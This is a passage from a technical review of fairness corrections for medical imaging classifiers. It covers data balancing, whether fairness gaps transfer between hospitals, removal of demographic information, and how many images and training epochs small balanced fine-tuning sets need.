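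$$Q(X,Y,Z)=P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution of images $X$, diagnoses and attributes, and $Q$ is the balanced one. Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best model for the balanced data will keep the same error rate, even if the link between attribute and diagnosis changes, under two conditions:

1. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the core features do not depend on the attribute.
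2. In the balanced data, the rest of the image adds nothing to the prediction once the core features are known.

The first condition fails if melanoma looks different on darker skin. According to Alloula and colleagues, a group's share of the data should matter most in that same case. Balancing the data can therefore help most when it isn't guaranteed to be enough.

Schrouff and colleagues illustrated the failures with a task in which models classified handwritten digits as low or high. Coloured noise at the top of the image was the misleading attribute. The researchers tested the models on images in which the noise was unrelated to the digit.

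| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the digit | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Jointly balanced, with a second misleading feature | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Jointly balanced, with the digit and the attribute both affecting the colour | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the simple case. It failed when a second feature, a green cross in one corner, was also correlated with the digit, much as chest drains are correlated with pneumothorax. It failed completely when the attribute and the digit jointly determined the colour, because balancing the two did not stop the colour from predicting the digit.

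The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the model to give similar predictions for different groups with the same label. SWiFT's fairness term has much the same aim. The penalty markedly improved worst-group accuracy when the digit and attribute both affected the colour. But with the second misleading feature, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the model relied entirely on the green cross. A fairness term can make a balanced set less effective if the researchers have overlooked another misleading feature.

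Removing a false link does not always require equal groups, either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for thousands of mixes of two classes and two groups. A fully balanced mix gave an average accuracy of 0.921 across the four combinations of class and group, but a tenth of all mixes reached at least 0.918. This is partly because groups of unequal size create no false link if the same share of each is diseased, as in the two-feature example.

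Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets of photographs or online comments. They also developed a method for choosing which cells to enlarge, based on how easily the core and misleading features can be read from the network. In one test on bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% when rare cells were shown more often until all four were equal, and 54.1% with the recommended unequal mix. The figures they report for discarding images instead contain an error, because worst-group accuracy is higher than the average over all groups. When they retrained only the last layer on bird and celebrity photographs, an unequal set worked about as well as a balanced set of the same size. This could make a correction set easier to assemble where images of one cell are hard to find, but they did not test it on medical images.

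## The view that a fairness correction holds only for the hospital where it was made

Some researchers argue that closing the gap at one hospital with a balanced set gives very little assurance that it will close at the next, because a gap depends on the patients and their images as well as on the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, write that fairness "is not an inherent property of a model" and that it depends on what happens to patients when someone acts on the model's output in a particular place.

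A gap in sensitivity between two groups can open at a new hospital even if the model stays the same. Suppose the scores of diseased patients in each group are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive. Sensitivity is then 0.69 in both groups. If a new hospital images one group on machines that lower every score by 0.5, that group's mean score falls to the cut-off and its sensitivity drops to 0.50, while the other group's stays at 0.69.

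If the scores of healthy patients centre on 0, the group's false positive rate also falls, from 0.31 to 0.16, while its AUC stays at 0.76. Lotfinia and colleagues found this kind of gap, and lowering the cut-off to 0 for the affected group would close it.

A correction can also create a gap at another hospital. Suppose the uneven machines are at the first hospital, and engineers close the gap there by training the model to raise the affected group's scores by 0.5. At a second hospital, where everyone has the same machines, that group's sensitivity is 0.84 versus 0.69 for the other group, and its false positive rate is 0.50 versus 0.31. The correction would have transferred if the model had learned to respond to the machine instead of the group.

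Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, write the gap at a new hospital as a sum. Let $L(g, D)$ be an error rate for group $g$ on dataset $D$. Then

$$\underbrace{L(g_1,D_{new})-L(g_2,D_{new})}_{\text{new gap}}=\underbrace{L(g_1,D_{old})-L(g_2,D_{old})}_{\text{old gap}}+\Delta_1-\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the rises in each group's error rate between the two hospitals. This is only arithmetic, but it shows that a correction acts on the old gap and leaves the other two terms to chance. In one case, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without disease had a gap of 0.1 percentage points between women and men in how often it called a sick patient healthy. On MIMIC-CXR that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2.

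### What changes between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the differences between hospitals by cause. The table applies four of these differences, one at a time, to one group in the example, starting from an assumed disease prevalence of 10%.

| Change in one group | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
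| None | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Disease three times as common | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Machines lower every score by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Records miss the quarter of cases with the lowest scores | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Later referral raises diseased patients' scores by 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

A change in disease frequency leaves both error rates alone, provided the disease looks the same as before. It therefore opens a statistical parity difference of about 0.08 and no equalised odds gap. The general condition appears in Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. A fixed model keeps its equalised odds gap if patients with the same group $a$ and diagnosis $y$ produce the same distribution of images $x$ at both hospitals:

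$$P_{new}(x\mid y,a)=P_{old}(x\mid y,a)$$

Disease frequency can vary widely between test sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the original hospital's test set were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Test sets that differ this much in disease frequency usually differ in other ways, and these also differed in patient age.

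A difference in image acquisition violates the condition. It creates a gap between the groups if the new machines scan one group more often or affect its images more. It can also cause a model to learn a false association during training. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate scan model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger patients. The model could learn that image quality predicts cancer, and it would then make new errors on scans from a clinic's ordinary machines.

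Differences in labelling can change the measured gap even when the model's predictions stay the same. In the table, the model flags the same patients as before, but its measured sensitivity rises to 0.92 because the hospital's records no longer label the cases that are hardest for the model to detect as positive. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except relabelling at least some of the images.

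Labelling errors in the training data do more harm when the patient's group is easy to recognise from the image. Jones and Glocker report an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier trained to recognise the group had an AUC below 0.9, because the model mostly recovered by learning from the other group's correct labels. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy when the group was easier to recognise, as in chest X-rays. A balanced dataset could therefore create an accuracy gap between groups if its labels are less reliable for one of them.

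Referral determines which patients appear in the data. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy-confirmed labels underrepresents harmless-looking lesions. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that selection that depends only on the image does not change the link between image and diagnosis. Selection that also depends on the diagnosis, or on something related to it, can change that link. If one group reaches a hospital at a later stage of disease, its cases are easier to detect, and the model will seem to favour that group.

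Pfohl and colleagues show that if a disease looks different in two groups, even a model that predicts as accurately as the images allow does not generally have equal error rates for both. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) draws the same conclusion for medical images, and warns that a gap in error rates alone is then unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias in the algorithm. A hospital that serves patients at different stages of disease may have a gap that no correction should remove completely.

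### A correction that made the next ward worse

Schrouff, who also led *Mind the Graph*, and colleagues looked for these changes in two real applications. The first was a skin-condition classifier with 26 categories for common conditions and one for everything else. They trained ten copies on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested them on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as accurate if the recorded condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 on Colombian ones.

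They then tested which parts of the data had changed. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets so that its presumed causes matched, then checked whether the variable still differed. The patients in Colombia were older, three conditions differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed among patients with the same condition. The images may differ partly because of how cases were photographed. Among women over 65 with one type of benign growth, the median number of pictures per case was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data, though the Colombian median is based on 18 cases.

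The researchers did not correct the skin model, so this shows only that a small gap at one site can become a large one elsewhere. In their second application, which does include a correction, they trained a model on the medical records of 17,641 patients from general units to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They tested it on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units. They then adjusted the model's predictions on the general units until the equalised odds gap there was almost zero.

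| | General units: before → after | Cardiac units: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups | 7 → 0.8 points | 7 → 11.4 points |
| Equalised odds gap | about 0.05 → 0.00001 | 0.05 → 0.16 |

Patients aged 45 to 64 had worse results than other age groups in the general units but better results in the cardiac ones. A correction that helps them in the general units would therefore add to their advantage in the cardiac units, which probably explains much of the harm.

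All the patients came from the same medical centre in Boston. A correction may therefore hold only for one ward or type of patient, and a hospital cannot assume that it covers every department. This evidence is indirect for medical images because the model used records and the researchers changed its predictions without fine-tuning it.

### Six X-ray collections

Yang and colleagues, most of whom also wrote *Change is Hard*, tested the idea on images. They trained models mainly on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections, which differ in the ways described above.

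| Collection | Location | Images | Patients aged 80 or over | Fluid around the lungs | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | no label | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
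| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 0.7% |

The models had four tasks: detecting fluid, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, and recognising an X-ray with no finding. The researchers looked at gaps by age, race, sex, and race combined with sex. They concentrated on the error that leaves a sick patient untreated, which is a missed disease in the first three tasks and a false "no finding" in the fourth. They compared six ways of training:

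- ordinary training;
- resampling by group;
- group DRO, which protects the worst cell;
- DANN, in which a second network tries to guess the patient's group from the features, and the main network learns to make it fail;
- CDANN, a version of DANN that takes the diagnosis into account;
- averaging the weights over the course of training, a general way to improve performance on new data.

Training each combination with 12 settings and three random starts produced 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. All six methods act during the original training instead of correcting a finished model with a small balanced set, although resampling is a similar idea.

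The corrections worked at the home hospital. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. For an enlarged heart, the age gap in missed cases was 20 points, and the best models trained with group DRO or DANN closed it while keeping a similar AUC. Resampling narrowed the gaps only in some cases. Yang and colleagues call a model "locally optimal" if no other model has a smaller gap at the same performance on data from the home hospital.

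Such models had drawbacks that the AUC does not measure. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

The researchers repeated the home-hospital tests on two other kinds of image. On 32,259 skin images from ISIC, gaps by age and sex were below 2 points, so there was little to correct. These tests did not cover skin tone. On 6,800 retinal photographs, the model's miss rate differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and by 3 points between the sexes. The tests at other hospitals used only chest X-rays.

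In those tests, models with a higher AUC at home also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but the gaps were much less predictable. Yang and colleagues correlated each model's gap at home with its gap on the other collections, for 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid and age, so a correction for that combination would probably transfer. It was negative in five combinations, where the models with the smallest gaps at home tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In the other eight, which include fluid and age, a smaller gap at home was a reasonable guide to a smaller gap elsewhere. These results are a reason not to rely on transfer, but they do not show that corrections usually fail.

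Differences in disease frequency do not fully explain the gaps. When the researchers rebalanced the home test set so that age, race and disease were no longer correlated, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

### Which models travelled best

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the home site. They first discarded every model whose AUC was well below that of the best ordinary model. Then, for each of 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, they compared the chosen model's fairness gap at the new site with the smallest gap there among the remaining models.

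Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital did worse on average than choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the patient's group. Of the six training methods, DANN, which removes this information, came closest to the smallest achievable gap. The researchers call models that stay accurate and fair at new hospitals "globally optimal" and suggest that removing demographic information may be the key to building them.

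They report p-values as low as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons, but they seem to have calculated them from 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 combinations. Adding more resamplings to a test of that kind lowers the p-value, so the size of the advantage matters more. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an article from MIT's news office, describes the models trained to hide the group as only slightly fairer at new hospitals than those trained to protect the worst-served group.

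Later work supports the finding about transfer better than it supports this explanation. Pfohl and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect gaps to change with the population. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer type of model on PadChest, a dataset from Spain. The model's rates of missed disease differed between women and men by at least 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and by age by more than 20 points for 45 of them. However, the study did not include a corrected model, so it could not track how such a model's gap changes from one country to another.

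Such tests remain rare. According to the review *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), 27 of 78 studies tested a model on data from a hospital whose data was not used in training, and 11 compared results between groups of mothers. None tested a fairness correction on new patients in a study planned in advance.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* challenges the explanation more directly. Yang and colleagues found that models whose features revealed more about age, race or sex had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the combinations they highlight. The later analysis tested whether models use that information. It fitted linear classifiers to the features of nine X-ray models, then removed the part of the features that predicted a characteristic and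 measured how much the AUC for disease fell.

Sex could be predicted from the features with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001 on average. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, and the gaps between racial groups were 30 to 75 times larger than that. The patient's other illnesses mattered more. Removing three characteristics together lowered the AUC by 0.026 without detectably narrowing the gaps by sex or age. The method can miss information that a deep network uses non-linearly, and the data come from only one hospital. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that the group information in these features causes the gaps.

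### Correcting on local data

The simplest reply is to correct the model at the hospital that will use it. Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the six-collection study, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own data and, when they have enough, train on that data too. This favours fine-tuning on a small balanced set, which a hospital can collect from its own patients even if it could never train a classifier from scratch. The set should come from the hospital that will use the model, because a developer who balances images from the original hospital corrects only the first term of the sum above.

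The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* also calls for local testing before clinical use, after finding that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside sites. But local testing needs more patients than many hospitals have. A hospital would need about 100 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap as large as the one in the opening example (0.69 compared with 0.50). The second hospital in the breast study had 27 malignant cases in all.

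Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early from the places where developers expect to use a model, to find out what differs before choosing a remedy. They also point out that separate tuning produces a different model for every site, which not every provider can maintain. A new scanner or referral policy could make even a local correction outdated, so they recommend monitoring fairness gaps after deployment.

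Some evidence suggests that corrections can still work in a new setting. SWiFT reduced the gap on two skin-image collections that were not part of its training data. Tests of this kind are more relevant to small balanced sets than Yang and colleagues' experiments are.

### Removing demographic information

The other reply is to prefer models that encode less about the patient's group, such as those trained with DANN. If a model encodes nothing about the group, it cannot rely on a link between group and disease that holds at one hospital but not another.

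Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing group features from a model cannot improve its accuracy on patients who resemble the training data. Removal either discards information that helps predict those patients' diagnoses or changes nothing, because a well-trained model already ignores features that don't help. It can improve accuracy only if the training data contain a link between group features and diagnosis that is absent where the model will be used. Removal is therefore a strategy for transferring a model elsewhere, and a poor choice for a hospital that corrects a model on its own patients.

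They then ran 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. In each case they created a bias against one group by dropping its images, altering them or changing their labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias had altered the images and the group was easy to recognise. Removing it lowered accuracy for both groups when the group was hard to recognise.

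This fits the success of DANN on chest X-rays, which clearly reveal a patient's age, sex and race. It suggests DANN will be less successful on skin lesions. In HAM10000, the AUC is 0.72 for recognising a patient's sex and 0.80 for age, so trying to remove either may also destroy features relevant to the disease. Skin tone lies in between.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues object to the goal itself in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (September 2026). They distinguish two ways to hide the group. Full invariance makes the features of the two groups look the same overall. Invariance within each diagnosis makes diseased patients look the same in both groups, and healthy patients too, but lets the groups differ in how many patients are diseased.

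Full invariance forces the model to give positive results equally often in both groups. If the disease is more common in one of them, the model must make mistakes to achieve this. With disease frequencies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ and error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$,

$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

In MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs was 12 percentage points more common in older patients than in younger ones, so a fully invariant model's error rates for the two groups would add up to at least 12 points, however good the images. Invariance within each diagnosis does not impose this minimum. It implies that both groups have the same true and false positive rates, and Parikh and colleagues prove that it still holds if the disease becomes more or less common in either group, as long as the disease looks the same.

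They tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and on two CheXpert tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (oedema) and detecting an enlarged heart. To create a difference in disease frequency between the sexes, they removed half of the diseased women from the X-ray data. The table compares ordinary training with the two kinds of invariance on both X-ray tasks and on the tabular dataset Dutch.

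| Data | Training | AUC for guessing the group | AUC for the task | SPD | EOdds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | Full invariance | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Within each diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Oedema | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Oedema | Full invariance | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Oedema | Within each diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
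| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart | Full invariance | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | Within each diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

As the theory predicts, full invariance on the Dutch data removed the difference in positive results, lowered AUC by 0.19 and made the equalised odds gap six times as large. The gap also grew in three of the other four tabular datasets. But on both X-ray tasks, full invariance roughly halved the gap and lowered AUC by only 0.01. The chest X-ray results are less negative than the paper's conclusion that removing demographic information can create new bias.

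Parikh and colleagues suggest that removing group information often helps because the removal is only partial. A classifier could still predict a patient's sex from the "invariant" X-ray features with an AUC of about 0.6. The researchers accept that ordinary models encode more about the group than they need, and recommend reducing this information to the smallest amount that still allows accurate and fair predictions. For labelled data, they see no reason to prefer full invariance over invariance within each diagnosis.

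Even the better method has drawbacks. On the oedema task, it overestimated risk for one sex relative to the other by 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point under ordinary training. It can also hide real differences in severity. If diseased patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the method has to give the same features to patients with different degrees of illness.

The two studies support different methods. Yang and colleagues found that DANN, which aims at full invariance, had the smallest average gaps at new hospitals. Parikh and colleagues' proof supports methods like CDANN, but it covers only changes in disease frequency, while the six X-ray collections also differ in their machines, labels and patients. Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at another hospital, so the experiment that could settle this has not been done.

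Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, avoid the dispute by leaving the features unchanged. They argue that ordinary training ties each group's scores to how common the disease was in that group's training images, and that a correction only needs to adjust the scores as if the disease were equally common in every group. In the earlier two-feature example, this would subtract the bias feature's 2.94 from the score and keep the core feature's 1.73.

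The method was tested on collapsed lungs in CheXpert, with groups defined by whether the patient had a chest drain. The training set was built so that 75% of the diseased patients had a drain. The ordinary model ranked a diseased patient without a drain above a healthy patient with one only 23% of the time (an AUC of 0.23). Resetting the scores raised this AUC to 0.73. For the easy comparison, diseased patients with a drain against healthy patients without one, the paper's table shows the AUC falling from 0.995 to 0.73, although its text describes a rise. The harmonic mean of the two AUCs is 0.73 for this method and 0.56 for last-layer retraining on a balanced set.

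The test set had only 100 images and came from the same collection as the training data. The method also requires each patient's group as an input when it makes a prediction, and it fits a separate adjustment to each group's scores at one hospital. If another hospital's machines lower one group's scores by 0.5, someone will have to fit that group's adjustment again.

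## How many images and how many training passes are needed

If each hospital has to correct a model on its own patients, the effort depends on how many images it must collect from each group. The most direct evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who ran SWiFT, their guided fine-tuning method, with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the balanced set and tested the corrected models on images from other collections.

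For skin tone, fine-tuning on only 700 of the roughly 3,600 balanced images gave the corrected model a higher AUC and smaller gaps on Fitzpatrick-17k than the source model. The results levelled off at around 1,400 images. These sets are about 1.5% and 3% the size of the original training set of 45,489 images. For age on chest X-rays, fine-tuning on a fifth of the 10,360 balanced images markedly reduced the gap on CheXpert and hardly changed the AUC.

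About 9% of the pooled ISIC images show a malignant lesion, by Xue and colleagues' counts. If the balanced set has the same share, 700 images include about 30 melanomas per group, and 1,400 include about 60. A hospital would also have to sort through roughly 2,200 images with skin-tone labels to find the 350 needed for the darker-skin half of a 700-image set, since only about 16% of the held-out ISIC images ended up in that half of the balanced set.

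The smaller sets may also have received less training. If the researchers trained for 20 epochs each time, 700 images gave the network about 110 updates, compared with 560 for the full set. Some of the benefit of more images could come from longer training, and a small set might do better with more epochs. The curves apply only to SWiFT. Balance-only fine-tuning of all the weights did not help even with the full 3,600 images, so 700 is not a general minimum.

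### Epochs and overfitting

Yan and colleagues first trained their skin model for 200 epochs and their X-ray model for 100. Fairness and AUC both improved after further training for 5% of those numbers (10 and 5 epochs). They settled at 10% (20 and 10 epochs), and AUC tended to fall beyond that. Xue and colleagues also used 10% for BMFT, with 5 epochs after an original 50.

The share is much smaller when counted in weight updates. Ten epochs on the balanced X-rays take about 810 updates, less than 2% of the roughly 48,000 in the original training. The effect of an update also depends on the learning rate. Xue and colleagues used rates of 0.001 and 0.003 for BMFT, 10 and 30 times the rate Yan and colleagues used to train their source models. A hospital copying a setting of "twenty epochs" would therefore also need to match the size of the set, the batch size and the learning rate.

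Yan and colleagues attribute the falling AUC to overfitting. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and the balanced skin set contains perhaps 300 melanomas. In the first few epochs, training usually lowers the loss fastest by adjusting features that many of these images share, which also helps with new patients. Later, the network can lower the loss further by memorising details of individual images, such as a hair across the lesion or the exact colour of the surrounding skin. Those details don't help with new patients, and learning them can overwrite features that do, so the AUC on other images declines while the loss on the balanced set keeps falling.

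The fairness term could cause a similar decline without overfitting. SWiFT gives this term most of the weight while it trains the feature extractor, so a long run may degrade features that the diagnosis needs. The AUC on the balanced set would help distinguish these explanations, but Yan and colleagues plot only the results on outside images. If the model is overfitting, the AUC on the balanced set should keep rising as the AUC elsewhere falls, whereas both should fall if the fairness term is damaging the features.

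The gap on the balanced set is a poor guide to when to stop, because a large network can close it there and leave it open for new patients, as Mao and colleagues found with faces. A hospital could choose a stopping point as follows:

1. Set aside about a fifth of the patients in each cell, keeping all the images of one patient together.
2. After every epoch, measure the loss on these patients, with equal weight for each cell, and the AUC within each group.
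3. Keep the version of the model with the lowest loss, provided that neither group's AUC has fallen below its starting value by more than a margin chosen in advance.
4. Repeat with different fifths set aside, take the median number of updates, and train once more on all the images for that long.

The loss is a better criterion here than the gap in sensitivity because it changes smoothly and uses every image. A fifth of a 700-image set would contain about six melanomas per group, so one changed prediction among them would move that group's sensitivity by 17 points.

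Yan and colleagues chose 20 and 10 epochs from curves measured on Fitzpatrick-17k and CheXpert, the same datasets they used for their main results. This probably inflates those results only a little, since they chose just one number per task and the curves were fairly flat at that point. But a hospital that corrects a model for its own patients has no second set of results, so it has to take images from its balanced set to choose the number of epochs.

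### What balancing discards

Suppose a hospital has $N$ labelled images from $k$ groups, and the smallest group supplies a share $s$ of them. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves

$$N_{balanced} = k\,s\,N$$

Xue and colleagues started with 9,925 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge, with four images of lighter skin for every one of darker skin. The formula gives $2 \times 0.2 \times 9{,}925 = 3{,}970$, close to the 4,024 they kept after balancing by skin tone. Balancing by sex removed far fewer images because the sexes were almost equally common. The table lists other examples, including two balanced by diagnosis as well as by group.

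| Starting images | Balanced by | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,925 skin images (BMFT) | Skin tone | 4,024 | 41% |
| 9,925 skin images (BMFT) | Sex | 9,084 | 92% |
| 15,376 chest X-rays (SWiFT) | Age | 10,360 | 67% |
| 15,376 chest X-rays (SWiFT) | Sex | 14,950 | 97% |
| 9,934 celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Gender and hair colour | 368 | 4% |
| Over 100,000 chest X-rays (NIH) | Age, sex and disease | 1,200 | about 1% |

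LaBonte and colleagues made the CelebA set, which is so small because the photographs available for retraining included only about 92 blond men, and every other group had to match that number.

Discarding images is not always necessary. LaBonte and colleagues retrained only the last layer and compared discarding images with keeping them all and drawing from the rare groups more often. Worst-cell accuracy differed by at most 2.6 points on the four standard benchmarks, and keeping all the images did better on three of them. Repeating images is riskier when all the weights are retrained, as the earlier results on memorisation showed. Neither approach adds new patients to the smallest cell.

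### Why the smallest cell sets the limit

The earlier balanced set of 400 patients shows why the total number of images can mislead. Each group has 20 patients with melanoma and 180 without, and the loss gives each of the four cells a quarter of the weight. If individual losses vary equally within every cell, with variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss has a sampling variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{16}\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{180}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{180}\right)$$

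The 40 patients with melanoma account for 90% of the random error. Adding thousands of healthy patients could remove at most a tenth of it, while another 40 with melanoma, 20 in each group, would remove 45%. Extra lighter-skinned patients with melanoma would reduce that group's half of the error, but they would not give the network examples of melanoma on darker skin.

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested how few examples of the rarest cells are enough. They started with a balanced set, removed some images from its worst-performing cells, and replaced them with others of the same class to keep the total constant. They then retrained the last layer with the classes balanced. The table gives worst-cell accuracy on the two image benchmarks.

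| Share of worst-cell images kept | Blond men in the CelebA set | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 44.1% | 72.4% |
| 5% | about 5 | 62.8% | 53.5% |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 72.0% | 63.1% |
| 25% | 23 | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 46 | 83.7% | 83.2% |
| 100% | 92 | 88.7% | 90.4% |

On CelebA, 23 photographs of blond men were enough for about three quarters of the improvement. Much of the improvement came from balancing the classes, since accuracy rose by almost 19 points with only about five such photographs. On Waterbirds, retraining did harm when the rarest groups had fewer than about ten images each, and most of the benefit required several times as many.

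The paper states that the first quarter of the worst-cell data brings 67% of the improvement on average, but the figures in its own table average 56%. They range from 7% on Waterbirds to 95% on the online comments of CivilComments. The average also includes MultiNLI, where retraining gained less than one point in total. A hospital should not assume that a quarter of a balanced set will bring two thirds of the improvement.

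The same researchers tried to reduce the number of labels. Their method, selective last-layer fine-tuning, compares the finished network with an earlier snapshot of itself and picks the images on which the two disagree most. People label the class of only those images, and the method fine-tunes the last layer on them. The researchers tried 20, 100 and 500 images. With the best settings, worst-cell accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.4% and 87.0% for retraining on a set with group labels.

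The method still needs some images with group labels to choose its settings, though a few may be enough. It remained effective with 1% of the usual number, or six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. Finding the rare group doesn't explain most of the selection's benefit, since blond men made up only 2% of the images it selected on CelebA, compared with 1% of those available. Randomly chosen images gave an average of 80.2%, with much more variation between runs. These experiments show that adjusting a last layer can take very few labels when the network already has good features. A skin-cancer classifier's features may be poor for darker skin, so the experiments don't establish that 20 labels would correct it.

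### Measuring the gap can take more patients than reducing it

A hospital also has to find out whether the correction worked. If sensitivity is about $p$ in both groups, and each group's test images include $n$ diseased patients, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a sensitivity of 70% and a margin of 5 points, $n$ is about 645 confirmed cases per group. At a disease frequency of 10%, a hospital would need to test about 6,450 consecutive patients per group to find them, or nearly 13,000 in all. By comparison, SWiFT narrowed the gap with 700 images. The hospital could save effort by collecting confirmed cases from its archive, but it would still need 1,290 across the two groups. A margin of 10 points would require about 161 cases per group.

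The false positive gap is easier to measure because healthy patients are more common. At a false positive rate of 10%, measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 277 healthy patients per group.

Testing the source and corrected models on the same patients also helps. If the correction changes the result for one diseased patient in ten, about 300 diseased patients per group are enough to estimate the change in the sensitivity gap to within 5 points, because the other 90% add no uncertainty. A hospital can therefore show that the gap has narrowed with fewer patients than it needs to measure the remaining gap.

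The next table shows the same calculation for three of the skin collections, using Xue and colleagues' counts. The calculation assumes that malignant lesions are equally common in both groups and that the model detects 70% of them.

| Test set | Malignant, lighter skin | Malignant, darker skin | Margin on the sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | about 1,438 | about 719 | ±4 points |
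| DDI | about 114 | about 57 | ±15 points |
| PAD-UFES-20 | about 49 | about 3 | over ±50 points |

If PAD-UFES-20's 52 melanomas are split 19 to 1 between lighter and darker skin, about three are on darker skin, so sensitivity in that group can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Xue and colleagues report the skin-tone gap on these images to four decimal places, but there are too few melanomas on darker skin to conclude anything from whether the gap rose or fell.

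DDI is large enough to reveal big gaps but not to measure small ones. SWiFT reduced the equalised odds gap on DDI by about 5 points. The study's error bars show how much the results varied across five versions of the model tested on the same images. They leave out the uncertainty from having about 57 malignant lesions on darker skin, so they make the result look more certain than it is. The Fitzpatrick-17k results are based on many more cancers.

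Ibrahim and colleagues propose using generated images to fill out small groups in a test set. They compared estimates from a small test set of 187 real patients and from a large set of generated chest CT images with those from a reference set of 746 real patients. For groups with fewer than 1,500 image slices in the small set, the generated images gave estimates closer to the reference, with an average error in the Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. For larger groups, the small real set was closer, with an error of 0.070, compared with 0.178 for the generated images.

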